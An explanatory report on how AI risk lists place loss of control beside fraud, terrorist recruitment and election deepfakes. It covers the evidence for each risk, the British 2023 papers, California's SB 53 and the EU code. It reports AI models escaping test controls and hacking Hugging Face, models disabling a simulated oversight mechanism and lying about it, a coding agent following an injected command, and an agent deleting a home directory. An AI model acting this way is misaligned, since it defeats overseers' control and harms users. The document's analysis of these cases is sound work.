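# Loss of control over AI beside fraud, terrorist recruitment and election deepfakes: how risk lists are built and how well each entry is supported

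## The four risks and the terms needed to compare them

A risk catalogue is a published list that names and groups the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. Governments, international bodies, companies and university groups compile these catalogues, and only some of the lists include estimates of how likely and how severe each entry is. The entries can differ greatly in kind. For example, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts fraud in one of its five risk groups and loss of human control over AI in another. Papers the British government published in 2023 covered a similar range of risks.

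People report fraud every day. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime from the American public in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364, or about 61 a day, contained a reference to AI. A loss of control over AI on a catastrophic scale has never happened. A reader who finds the two next to each other on a risk list may reasonably wonder what they have in common, and whether one standard of evidence can serve for both.

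### The four risks

The catalogues mostly cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind today's chatbots and agents. Four of the risks they list for it are AI-assisted fraud, terrorist recruitment, election disruption by deepfakes, and loss of control.

In AI-assisted fraud, criminals take people's money by using AI to write messages, invent profiles or imitate voices. In a "distress" scam, for example, a caller might use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild in trouble and ask for cash. Victims told the FBI they lost more than $5 million this way in 2025. Investment scams cost far more, with $632 million in losses across complaints that had a reported link to AI. In these scams, AI lets one gang hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once or fake a celebrity's endorsement.

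Terrorist recruitment becomes an AI risk when a violent group uses AI to make propaganda or win over possible members. A hypothetical recruiter might set a chatbot to talk privately with several hundred sympathisers, each in their own language, and step in only when one of them seems ready to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, mentions in passing that political actors may use AI systems to spread extremist views.

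A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Bengio and colleagues also use the word for depictions of invented events. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video on social media falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. According to the World Internet Conference, the platform removed the video for breaking its rules after people reported it.

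Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Definitions in different catalogues range from a passing lapse to a permanent one. The risk mainly concerns AI agents, systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. The clearest recent small-scale example dates from July 2026, when several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking ability. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks the models had been given. The breach was serious but far from catastrophic, since OpenAI was able to investigate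 it and publish an account the following month.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin lay in the same spot throughout training. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because people can switch off or retrain a misaligned system that lacks the means to prevent them. Loss of control becomes a concern when a misaligned system is also capable enough to resist correction.

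### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, people use "risk" to mean three different things. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as the sale of cheap voice-cloning software to anyone. A harm is the damage itself, such as a grandparent losing their savings to a voice-cloning scam. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

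The simplest way to combine a risk's probability and cost is to multiply them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. Americans reported $893 million in losses from AI-related online crime in 2025, so the two risks would look about equally large, even though the crime has thousands of victims every year and the disaster would have none in almost every year. A catalogue can therefore list such different risks side by side without anyone having made a mistake. But the comparison depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which may have very little support.

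Confusing hazards with harms leads to miscounting. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents and AI hazards together. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. These totals include events in which nobody was hurt, so they are not a count of people harmed.

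### Misuse and system behaviour

In fraud, terrorist recruitment and election deepfakes, a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. In loss of control, the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, and perhaps nobody intended it. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction by covering malicious use and malfunctions in separate sets of chapters, with loss of control under malfunctions.

The difference affects what an investigator looks for. Misuse has perpetrators with familiar motives, and usually victims who can go to the police, so the evidence is much like that for any other crime. With loss of control, the investigator has to study the system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to be met: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Much of the dispute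 about loss of control is over whether AI systems have a propensity to escape supervision, which needs proving in a way that a criminal's willingness to steal hardly does.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to throw off human control, out of malice or from a belief that such systems ought to be free. The July 2026 incident is hard to classify for a different reason. OpenAI's staff had set the models to work on hacking tests, so the hacking itself was no surprise, but nobody had asked the models to attack the targets they chose.

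### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for the four risks is of four kinds, which can be ranked by how directly each shows that harm has occurred.

Harms counted in official statistics, such as the FBI's, are at the top. These statistics cover many cases under fixed definitions, so they can supply a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in the past. Base rates are the usual starting point for estimating how likely an event is. In 2025, about 2.2% of complaints to the FBI's centre referred to AI. But such figures include only what people notice and choose to report.

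Documented single cases, such as the Connolly video and the break-in at Hugging Face, come next. The Hugging Face case is unusually well attested, because two independent research firms published technical reports on it alongside OpenAI's own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One well-attested case proves that something can happen, but not how often. Counting cases in the press does not establish the frequency either, because the count rises when journalists become more interested as well as when events become more common. The World Internet Conference attaches that warning to the OECD figures.

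Experiments under test conditions rank below these. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Experiments can isolate a cause and, unlike crime statistics, reveal a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone. But a contrived scenario can draw out behaviour that would never appear in ordinary use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over outside it.

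The lowest level of evidence consists of arguments about how training works and what more capable systems might do, and surveys of what specialists expect. Specialists disagree widely about loss of control. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Each rung on the evidence ladder applies to a specific claim, not a whole topic. "AI agents have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems" is a documented case, while "AI agents could escape human control for good" rests on experiments and argument. A catalogue could list both under "loss of control", and a careless reader may assume the second is as well supported as the first. A claim's rung also doesn't indicate how severe the harm would be. For example, the World Internet Conference describes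 the evidence for its catastrophic group as coming mainly from capability tests and expert assessments, and in the same table calls the potential consequences severe.

### What AI added

At every rung there is a further question to ask, which is what AI contributed. The marginal effect of AI is the harm it adds to what would have happened without it:

marginal effect = harm with AI − harm without AI

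Only the first term on the right can be observed, and the $893 million in AI-related losses is an example. The FBI points out that people doctored audio and video for decades before these tools became common, and a swindler who used a chatbot to write emails might have done nearly as well without one. If 90% of the money would have been lost anyway, AI added about $89 million. But reported losses can also miss AI's involvement. Total losses to investment scams exceeded $8 billion, compared with $632 million in complaints with a reported link to AI, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may have been involved. The reported sum could therefore overstate or understate what AI added, and we can't tell which from the sum alone.

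Experiments can do better because they can include a comparison group. In a study of political propaganda with 8,221 participants, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written text raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people. The comparison suggests that each AI-written text was no more persuasive than the human propaganda, and that any extra harm would have to come from lower cost or greater volume.

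For loss of control the subtraction works differently, because without AI there is no event. The task is to separate the system's behaviour from the arrangements people made around it. The models in the July incident were running under reduced safeguards. In a separate set of incidents at Anthropic, another AI developer, badly configured test environments let models reach outside systems, according to the World Internet Conference. An incident caused mainly by a configuration error is weaker evidence of a tendency to escape than one in which a model overcame properly configured barriers.

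Bengio and colleagues use a narrower comparison, "marginal risk", which they define as the risk that one model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new voice-cloning tool can have almost no marginal risk because a dozen others are already on sale, even though voice cloning as a whole has made fraud considerably easier.

### When there are no incidents to count

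An absence of recorded cases should be interpreted differently for a common crime and for a rare disaster. If criminals cheated 10,000 people a year with cloned voices, and only one victim in a hundred reported it and mentioned AI, the authorities would still expect about 100 reports and would almost certainly receive at least one. Having no reports would therefore be good evidence that the crime was rare, provided that somebody was recording them. The FBI's three-year comparison for victims over 60, for example, has no figures for AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024 because the bureau did not yet record that category, so the gap is not evidence that such crimes were rare.

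Reports can also undercount a common crime, but they still provide a figure that can be corrected. Some victims of AI-enabled fraud don't report it because they are embarrassed, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. The group appears to have applied a single multiplier throughout, which would correct for victims who don't report but not for victims who never knew that AI was involved.

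There is no such number for a rare disaster. If it has a constant probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. About four years have passed since ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to the public. With an annual probability of 1%, four years without a disaster would be 96% likely; with 5%, they would still be 81% likely. Their absence would be surprising, in the usual sense of having less than a 1 in 20 chance, only if the annual probability were above roughly 53%, so it rules out little besides the very highest estimates of the risk.

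Even that calculation overstates how much we can learn from the record, because it treats p as constant while the systems keep changing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a severe loss of control. If they were right, someone who thinks the danger will become grave and someone who thinks it will never arrive would both have predicted no catastrophe in those years, so the absence of one doesn't count against either view. Smaller incidents such as the one in July are more informative, since they show how often today's systems get past their limits. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them still requires an argument about what more capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

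## Setting the scope: purpose, time horizon and the threshold for catastrophe

A compiler has to choose a risk list's purpose, its time horizon and the amount of harm an entry must be able to cause before collecting any risks. These choices largely decide whether loss of control ends up beside fraud, but readers easily miss them, as they tend to sit in an introduction or a definitions clause. For example, a compiler whose list covers only the next year or two can skip most of the argument about what more capable AI systems would do, but someone planning for the next thirty years has to address it.

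The British government published three papers on AI risk together in October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Because the papers came out at the same time, the differences between them reflect scope far more than new evidence.

### Three papers, three purposes

The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three documents in the set: a discussion paper on the most capable AI models, an assessment of generative AI up to 2025 based partly on intelligence material, and a Government Office for Science paper of scenarios to 2030. Generative AI creates content such as text, images or sound.

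The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* has three headings for individual risks: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Officials wrote it to support the summit and make the case for more research, which helps explain why loss of control has its own heading even though the paper calls it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and reports that many experts think it very unlikely. Someone arguing for research can treat disagreement among experts as a reason to include a risk, whereas a police chief deciding where to send officers next year would more sensibly treat it as a reason to wait.

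The other three risks are harder to find in the paper. Fraud appears in the section on cyber risks, which mentions criminals using AI to imitate the voices of trusted contacts. The paper lists deepfakes under misuse, as a tool of disinformation, and falling public trust in elections under societal harms. Terrorist recruitment has no entry of its own, and radicalisation appears mainly as an unintended effect of how chatbots behave. Officials wrote that "there are many risks we omit", so a missing entry doesn't mean they judged the risk to be small.

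The discussion paper also limits its scope to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models. Officials expressly left out narrower systems such as the image generator DALL·E 3. Strictly applied, that boundary would exclude some of the tools people use to make deepfakes.

The summit had an even narrower purpose. Its organisers focused on loss of control and on misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and biological weapons. They placed crime and election disruption in a wider discussion of AI's effects on society.

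### A horizon of 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* has nearly the opposite emphasis. It covers only key risks up to 2025 and leaves out military uses, on the grounds that AI was developing too fast to assess easily. Part of the forecast covers only "the next 18 months". Much of the annex concerns "threat actors", people who might use the technology to do harm.

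In the annex, officials forecast that criminals were "highly likely" to adopt generative AI at the same rate as the general population, with some innovative groups moving earlier. They also thought criminal use of it was "highly likely" to increase the frequency and sophistication of scams, fraud, impersonation, voice cloning, ransomware, currency theft, data harvesting and child sexual abuse images. They thought criminals were less likely to succeed in using it to create novel malware by 2025.

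The forecast on terrorism is more guarded. Officials wrote that, over the period to 2025, generative AI "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities" in recruitment, radicalisation, propaganda, fundraising, attack planning and weapons development. But they judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using it for sophisticated physical attacks.

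The annex forecast that risks to political systems and societies would become more likely by 2025, and as significant as digital risks such as fraud and hacking, which it rated the most likely and highest-impact group over the period. It also said that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and might erode public trust in government and increase polarisation and extremism. The annex mentions deepfakes but not elections.

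A separate list in the annex gives six "most significant risks" that could appear by 2025: cyber-attacks, increased digital vulnerabilities, erosion of trust in information, political and societal influence, insecure use and misuse, and weapon instruction. Loss of control is not on the list. Fraud and terrorist recruitment have no entries of their own either, although officials discuss both elsewhere in the annex. The nearest thing to loss of control is a warning that unanticipated risks will almost certainly arise, including some from the unpredictability of AI systems.

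Loss of control is probably missing from those six entries because the list ends in 2025, not because the government dismissed the risk. According to the discussion paper, the AI systems of 2023 lacked the capabilities to pose a significant risk of this kind. Anyone who accepted that judgement could reasonably leave the risk off a list with such a short time horizon.

Two compilers who agree on every fact could still disagree on whether to include a risk if their lists have different end dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is zero up to the end of 2027 and 2% a year from 2028. The probability is then zero for a list that ends in 2025. A list that ends in 2035 covers eight years in which the catastrophe could happen, so the probability is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%.

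### What "highly likely" means

The annex ends with a probability yardstick, a table that gives the percentage range each phrase stands for. The examples below paraphrase forecasts from elsewhere in the annex.

| Phrase | Probability | Forecast that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
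| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up technologies such as quantum computing by 2025 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Activists and lone actors use generative AI for ideological, political and personal ends |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals' use of generative AI makes fraud more frequent and sophisticated |
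| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI keeps lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers |

The yardstick stops readers from attaching different odds to the same phrase. "Unlikely" can mean a chance of more than one in three, though some people may read it as "no". The ranges also have gaps between them, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 77% has to choose the range above or below. If the forecasters are well calibrated, eight or nine out of ten events they call "highly likely" should happen, so a single miss doesn't prove them wrong.

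However, the probability of an increase doesn't indicate its size. The forecast on crime would be correct whether fraud rose by 1% or doubled. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints goes back only to 2025, so it can't show even the direction of change.

The forecasts on terrorist recruitment and politics are even harder to check. The recruitment forecast uses the phrase "has the potential to", which is not on the yardstick and which no outcome could contradict, since a potential can go unused. The political forecast at least has a direction and a comparison with digital risks, but officials gave it no probability and no unit for measuring significance. Of the three misuse risks, only fraud received a forecast with odds attached, and loss of control received none.

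### Sunak's ranking

Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, presented the papers at the Royal Society on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He first listed chemical and biological weapons, then terrorist groups, which could use AI "to spread fear and destruction on an even greater scale", and then criminals, who could exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He put loss of control last, as a risk "in the most unlikely but extreme cases".

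Sunak said that loss of control over AI was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious. He therefore ranked it lowest for likelihood and highest for severity, without giving a clear order for the other risks. He did not mention terrorist recruitment or elections.

This differs from the annex, in which digital risks have the highest impact, because officials assessed impact up to 2025, while Sunak was considering how bad an event would be if it ever happened. He also used the speech to announce an AI Safety Institute that would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and a remit that wide is easier to justify with a wide list of risks.

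### Two legal thresholds

The British discussion paper uses the word "catastrophic" without giving a number. That is adequate for a debate, but a company with legal duties needs to know which risks those duties cover. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, uses figures to define those risks. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies.

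Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing at least one of the following in it:

- providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
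- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

European law has no such figures. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Its safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre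 at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the code must always assess these four. They must also look for others, and the chapter offers examples to help.

| Risk | Does SB 53 admit it? | Does the EU code admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight and one incident could cost more than $1 billion | Not by name, though "economic security" is among the examples |
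| Terrorist recruitment | No | Not by name, though "radicalising" content is among the examples |
| Election deepfakes | No | Partly, under harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | Yes, if one incident could pass either figure | Yes, by name and with no figure for harm |

SB 53 covers some fraud because its definition of theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by deceiving its owner. But most AI-assisted fraud doesn't meet the oversight condition, because a criminal is in charge of it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk would include terrorists using a model to design a nerve agent, but not using it to recruit followers.

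A threshold measured in deaths and property damage is a poor fit for election deepfakes. A fake video that changed the result of a national election might do more damage than the loss of $1 billion in property without killing anyone or destroying anything. The three kinds of conduct don't cover such a video either.

The EU code does cover the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and mentions that this could undermine democratic processes. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the reference but called the framing "too vague", particularly on electoral integrity. A mass scam or recruitment drive might also count as harmful manipulation if the definition is read broadly. If not, a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models because older and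 cheaper tools can do the same thing. Whether the rules apply would then depend on the marginal effect of advanced models.

The two texts also treat loss of control differently. Under the EU code, the risk is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In California, evading control counts as catastrophic only if the incident could also cause deaths, injuries or destruction on the required scale. A model that escaped its operator's control but could do little damage would be an example of the EU risk, but would fall well short of California's threshold.

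Both sets of rules also have a training-compute threshold for models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, according to a statement by the drafting group's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered by the European rules, at least by presumption, but not by California's.

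### One large loss or many small ones

Let L₁, L₂, … Lₙ be the losses in n separate incidents, and let T be the threshold. SB 53's condition depends on the largest loss, whereas a measure of total harm would add them up:

single-incident test: max(L₁, L₂, … Lₙ) > T

total-harm test: L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > T

The FBI's figures for 2025 show how much depends on whether a $1 billion threshold applies to total losses or to a single incident. Losses in the AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 ($893 million over 22,364 complaints). At that average, total losses would exceed $1 billion after slightly more than 25,000 complaints, which would take a little over 13 months to accumulate at the 2025 rate. No number of such complaints would meet the single-incident threshold, because each is counted separately. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion a year,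 more than six times the threshold, but no single case comes close to $1 billion.

The same applies to deaths. A product that killed one person a week would kill 52 in a year, which is above SB 53's threshold of 50, but it would never cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

Total harm depends on the period over which it is added up. A nuisance that costs $10 million a year reaches $1 billion over a century. A compiler who prefers totals therefore has to choose a period, such as one year, and defend it. A sudden loss can also reasonably be treated as worse than a gradual one of the same size, because banks, insurers and police forces can adapt to a steady stream of fraud, while a single event can overwhelm them before anyone learns from it.

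The single-incident rule suits the purpose of California's SB 53, whose opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A general risk catalogue has a different purpose, and applying the SB 53 threshold to it would exclude ordinary fraud, whatever its total cost.

Whether harm counts as catastrophic also depends on what counts as one incident, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident" on its own. If an unsupervised AI agent cheated 30,000 people out of $40,000 each in a month, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. That would be a catastrophe if a court treated the campaign as one incident, but not if it counted each fraud separately.

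Loss of control can also be gradual. The British discussion paper describes two ways it could happen: AI systems might actively seek influence, or people might hand over important decisions bit by bit until taking them back became too difficult. The second could do more damage than the first without any single event causing $1 billion in losses.

### The thresholds in use in 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which they design themselves. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had violated it when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, as Fortune (2026) reported. The accusation did not involve deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The state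 attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. For a loss of control, one death or bodily injury is enough, which is a lower bar than the one for catastrophic risk. Even so, Jonathan Snow, a senior official in that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the July hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Pho (2026) reported his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

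The hack caused no known injuries and no losses near $1 billion, so it could plausibly have qualified only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. That clause requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. It is debatable whether a test of hacking ability falls under that exclusion. In any case, the state did not treat the hack as reportable under the law, whose opening findings mention loss of control.

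OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 24 August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October). Bonta sued in November, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had a duty to report the hack under SB 53 is a separate question.

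The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

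New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, as Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*. On 7 December, California legislators introduced two further bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *RTFB*. AB 1 would build on SB 53, and SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research and development. Neither bill is law. A draft federal bill would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

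SB 53 also requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review covers which models and developers are subject to the law, but not the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds or the single-incident rule.

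## Collecting risks and sorting them into categories

After settling the scope, a compiler can find entries by combining lists that others have published, asking experts to review the research, collecting reports of harm, or writing down what one organisation thinks it should worry about. Fraud appears with almost any of these methods, but terrorist recruitment and loss of control may get less attention or be left out, depending on the method. Sorting the entries into categories can also make a risk look larger or smaller before anyone has estimated how likely it is.

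### Pooling earlier lists

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier documents. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it.

In April 2024 the reviewers searched an academic index and seven preprint servers for works that mentioned AI, some kind of framework or review, and a risk, harm or hazard. They also followed citations and asked experts for missing works. This produced 17,288 records, too many to read, so they used software that learns from reviewers' choices and shows the most promising records first. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

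The team copied out each risk word for word, and one reviewer then placed it in two classifications. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment (the system's release for use). The domain classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". About 13% of the entries were too vague to put in a domain or didn't describe a risk.

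For each classification, the team took a published scheme and revised it until the entries fitted. The domains began as a six-area taxonomy of language-model risks, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Risks related to the safety of AI systems were among the most common that didn't fit, so the repository has a seventh domain for them. Most of what people mean by loss of control had no obvious place in the 2022 scheme.

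Slattery and colleagues excluded works not in English and works about a single category of risk, industry or tool. That is reasonable for a study of broad classifications, but it means that a specialist study of terrorist propaganda or election deepfakes can't contribute an entry, however good it is. Those risks get in only if a general list includes them. The database also has no estimates of likelihood or severity, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks in the same way.

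### Counting mentions

On average, the pooled frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters include something from the domain on AI system safety, while only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. These shares measure how often frameworks include a topic, not how dangerous it is. The three-quarters figure also doesn't show how many frameworks include loss of control, because the AI system safety domain covers ordinary unreliability too.

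The authors of risk lists also read one another. Of the first 43 documents, 13 came from following citations, and the set includes several similar taxonomies related to Weidinger's. Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement between connected sources is worth. If the judgements in n lists all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent lists:

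effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between lists is 0.5, a made-up figure, 50 lists are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even 50 fully independent lists would show only that 50 teams thought the risk worth naming, which is on the lowest rung of the evidence ladder.

The total of 1,725 also needs care because it includes both categories and subcategories. A framework with a heading on privacy and a subheading on leaks of private data adds two risks to the count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. This increase measures how much people were writing rather than how many new dangers there were.

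The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows the listed risks in each subdomain beside recorded incidents and governance documents. Readers could easily spot a subdomain with many listed risks but few incidents, though they would still have to work out whether the harm is rare, hard to detect or yet to come.

### A review mandated by governments

Slattery and colleagues tried to include every list that met their criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more selective. The countries at the Bletchley summit mandated the series, and for this edition 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one person to an advisory panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the contributing experts. These independent experts had full discretion over the content, so a country's nomination doesn't mean that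 it endorses every finding.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the wide use of AI across society. Because Bengio and colleagues weigh the research on each risk instead of counting who has mentioned it, a risk's inclusion in their report is a better guide to the evidence than its inclusion in the MIT database.

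The method still has gaps. A review of published science can cover little where scientists have published little, which may be part of the reason extremism gets only a passing mention. Such a review also goes out of date quickly. The writers stopped taking evidence in December 2025, so they could not include the Hugging Face break-in seven months later.

The name of the third class, "systemic risks", can also mislead. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four "systemic risks". The Safety Report classes it as a malfunction and uses "systemic risks" for a separate category, so merging entries by label would combine different kinds of risk. Slattery and colleagues compare this kind of confusion to what psychologists call "jingle jangle fallacies", in which people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing.

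### Building up from reports of harm

A third approach starts with reported incidents. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's monitor has more than 17,000 AI incidents, which it finds by using language models to search international news, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions, has over 1,600 reports. Both cover AI incidents in general, so much of the tenfold difference presumably comes from how they collect and count.

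Even a single record involves interpretation. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), a typical entry, describes how three South Korean companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, banned an AI agent that can control computers. According to the AI-generated summary, the agent had led to "incidents of data exposure". The explanation of the entry's label refers instead to "credible and serious security vulnerabilities", which are a reason to call something a hazard. The same story could count as a harm or a possible harm, depending on which sentence a reader relies on.

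Rowe and colleagues looked for harms that never reach the news. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to filter them, which selected 575,000 as describing harm from AI. They deliberately made the filter broad, and in a sample they checked, 30% of the selected posts were not about AI harm. The model then extracted short concepts from the posts, merged the duplicates and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The processing cost about $3,500.

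Two of the researchers then compared the result with the MIT scheme. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains, including fraud and large-scale disinformation. They partly covered eight, including the three most relevant to loss of control: AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and loss of human agency. They did not cover the other three.

The Reddit category closest to loss of control is "Runaway Autonomous Agent Actions and Infinite Loops". One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another case, a coding assistant ran a malicious command hidden in an installation error message, which let a hacker into the user's computer. Such posts rose steeply in early 2026, but so did the number of people using agents, so the rise doesn't show that agents had become harder to control. The cases, which are anonymous and unverified,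 suggest that small lapses of control are a familiar experience, but they provide no evidence about whether an AI system could escape control permanently.

The researchers included hypothetical harms only where the writer clearly expressed distress. They would therefore leave out a calm argument that AI might one day escape human control, but would count a post from someone losing sleep over that possibility as psychological harm.

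None of the Reddit categories covers terrorist recruitment. Radicalisation appears under "Recommender System Manipulation and Bias", as a side effect of algorithms that recommend extreme content. This is unsurprising, because more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the writer, and someone being recruited by a violent group has little reason to report it as a harm. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so scams aimed at the elderly are probably underrepresented.

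News coverage has its own biases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, into MIT's seven domains. Malicious use featured in 31% of articles in the United States and 39% in Australia, the lowest and highest shares of the six countries. The domain that includes loss of human agency got the least coverage in every country, at about 9% overall.

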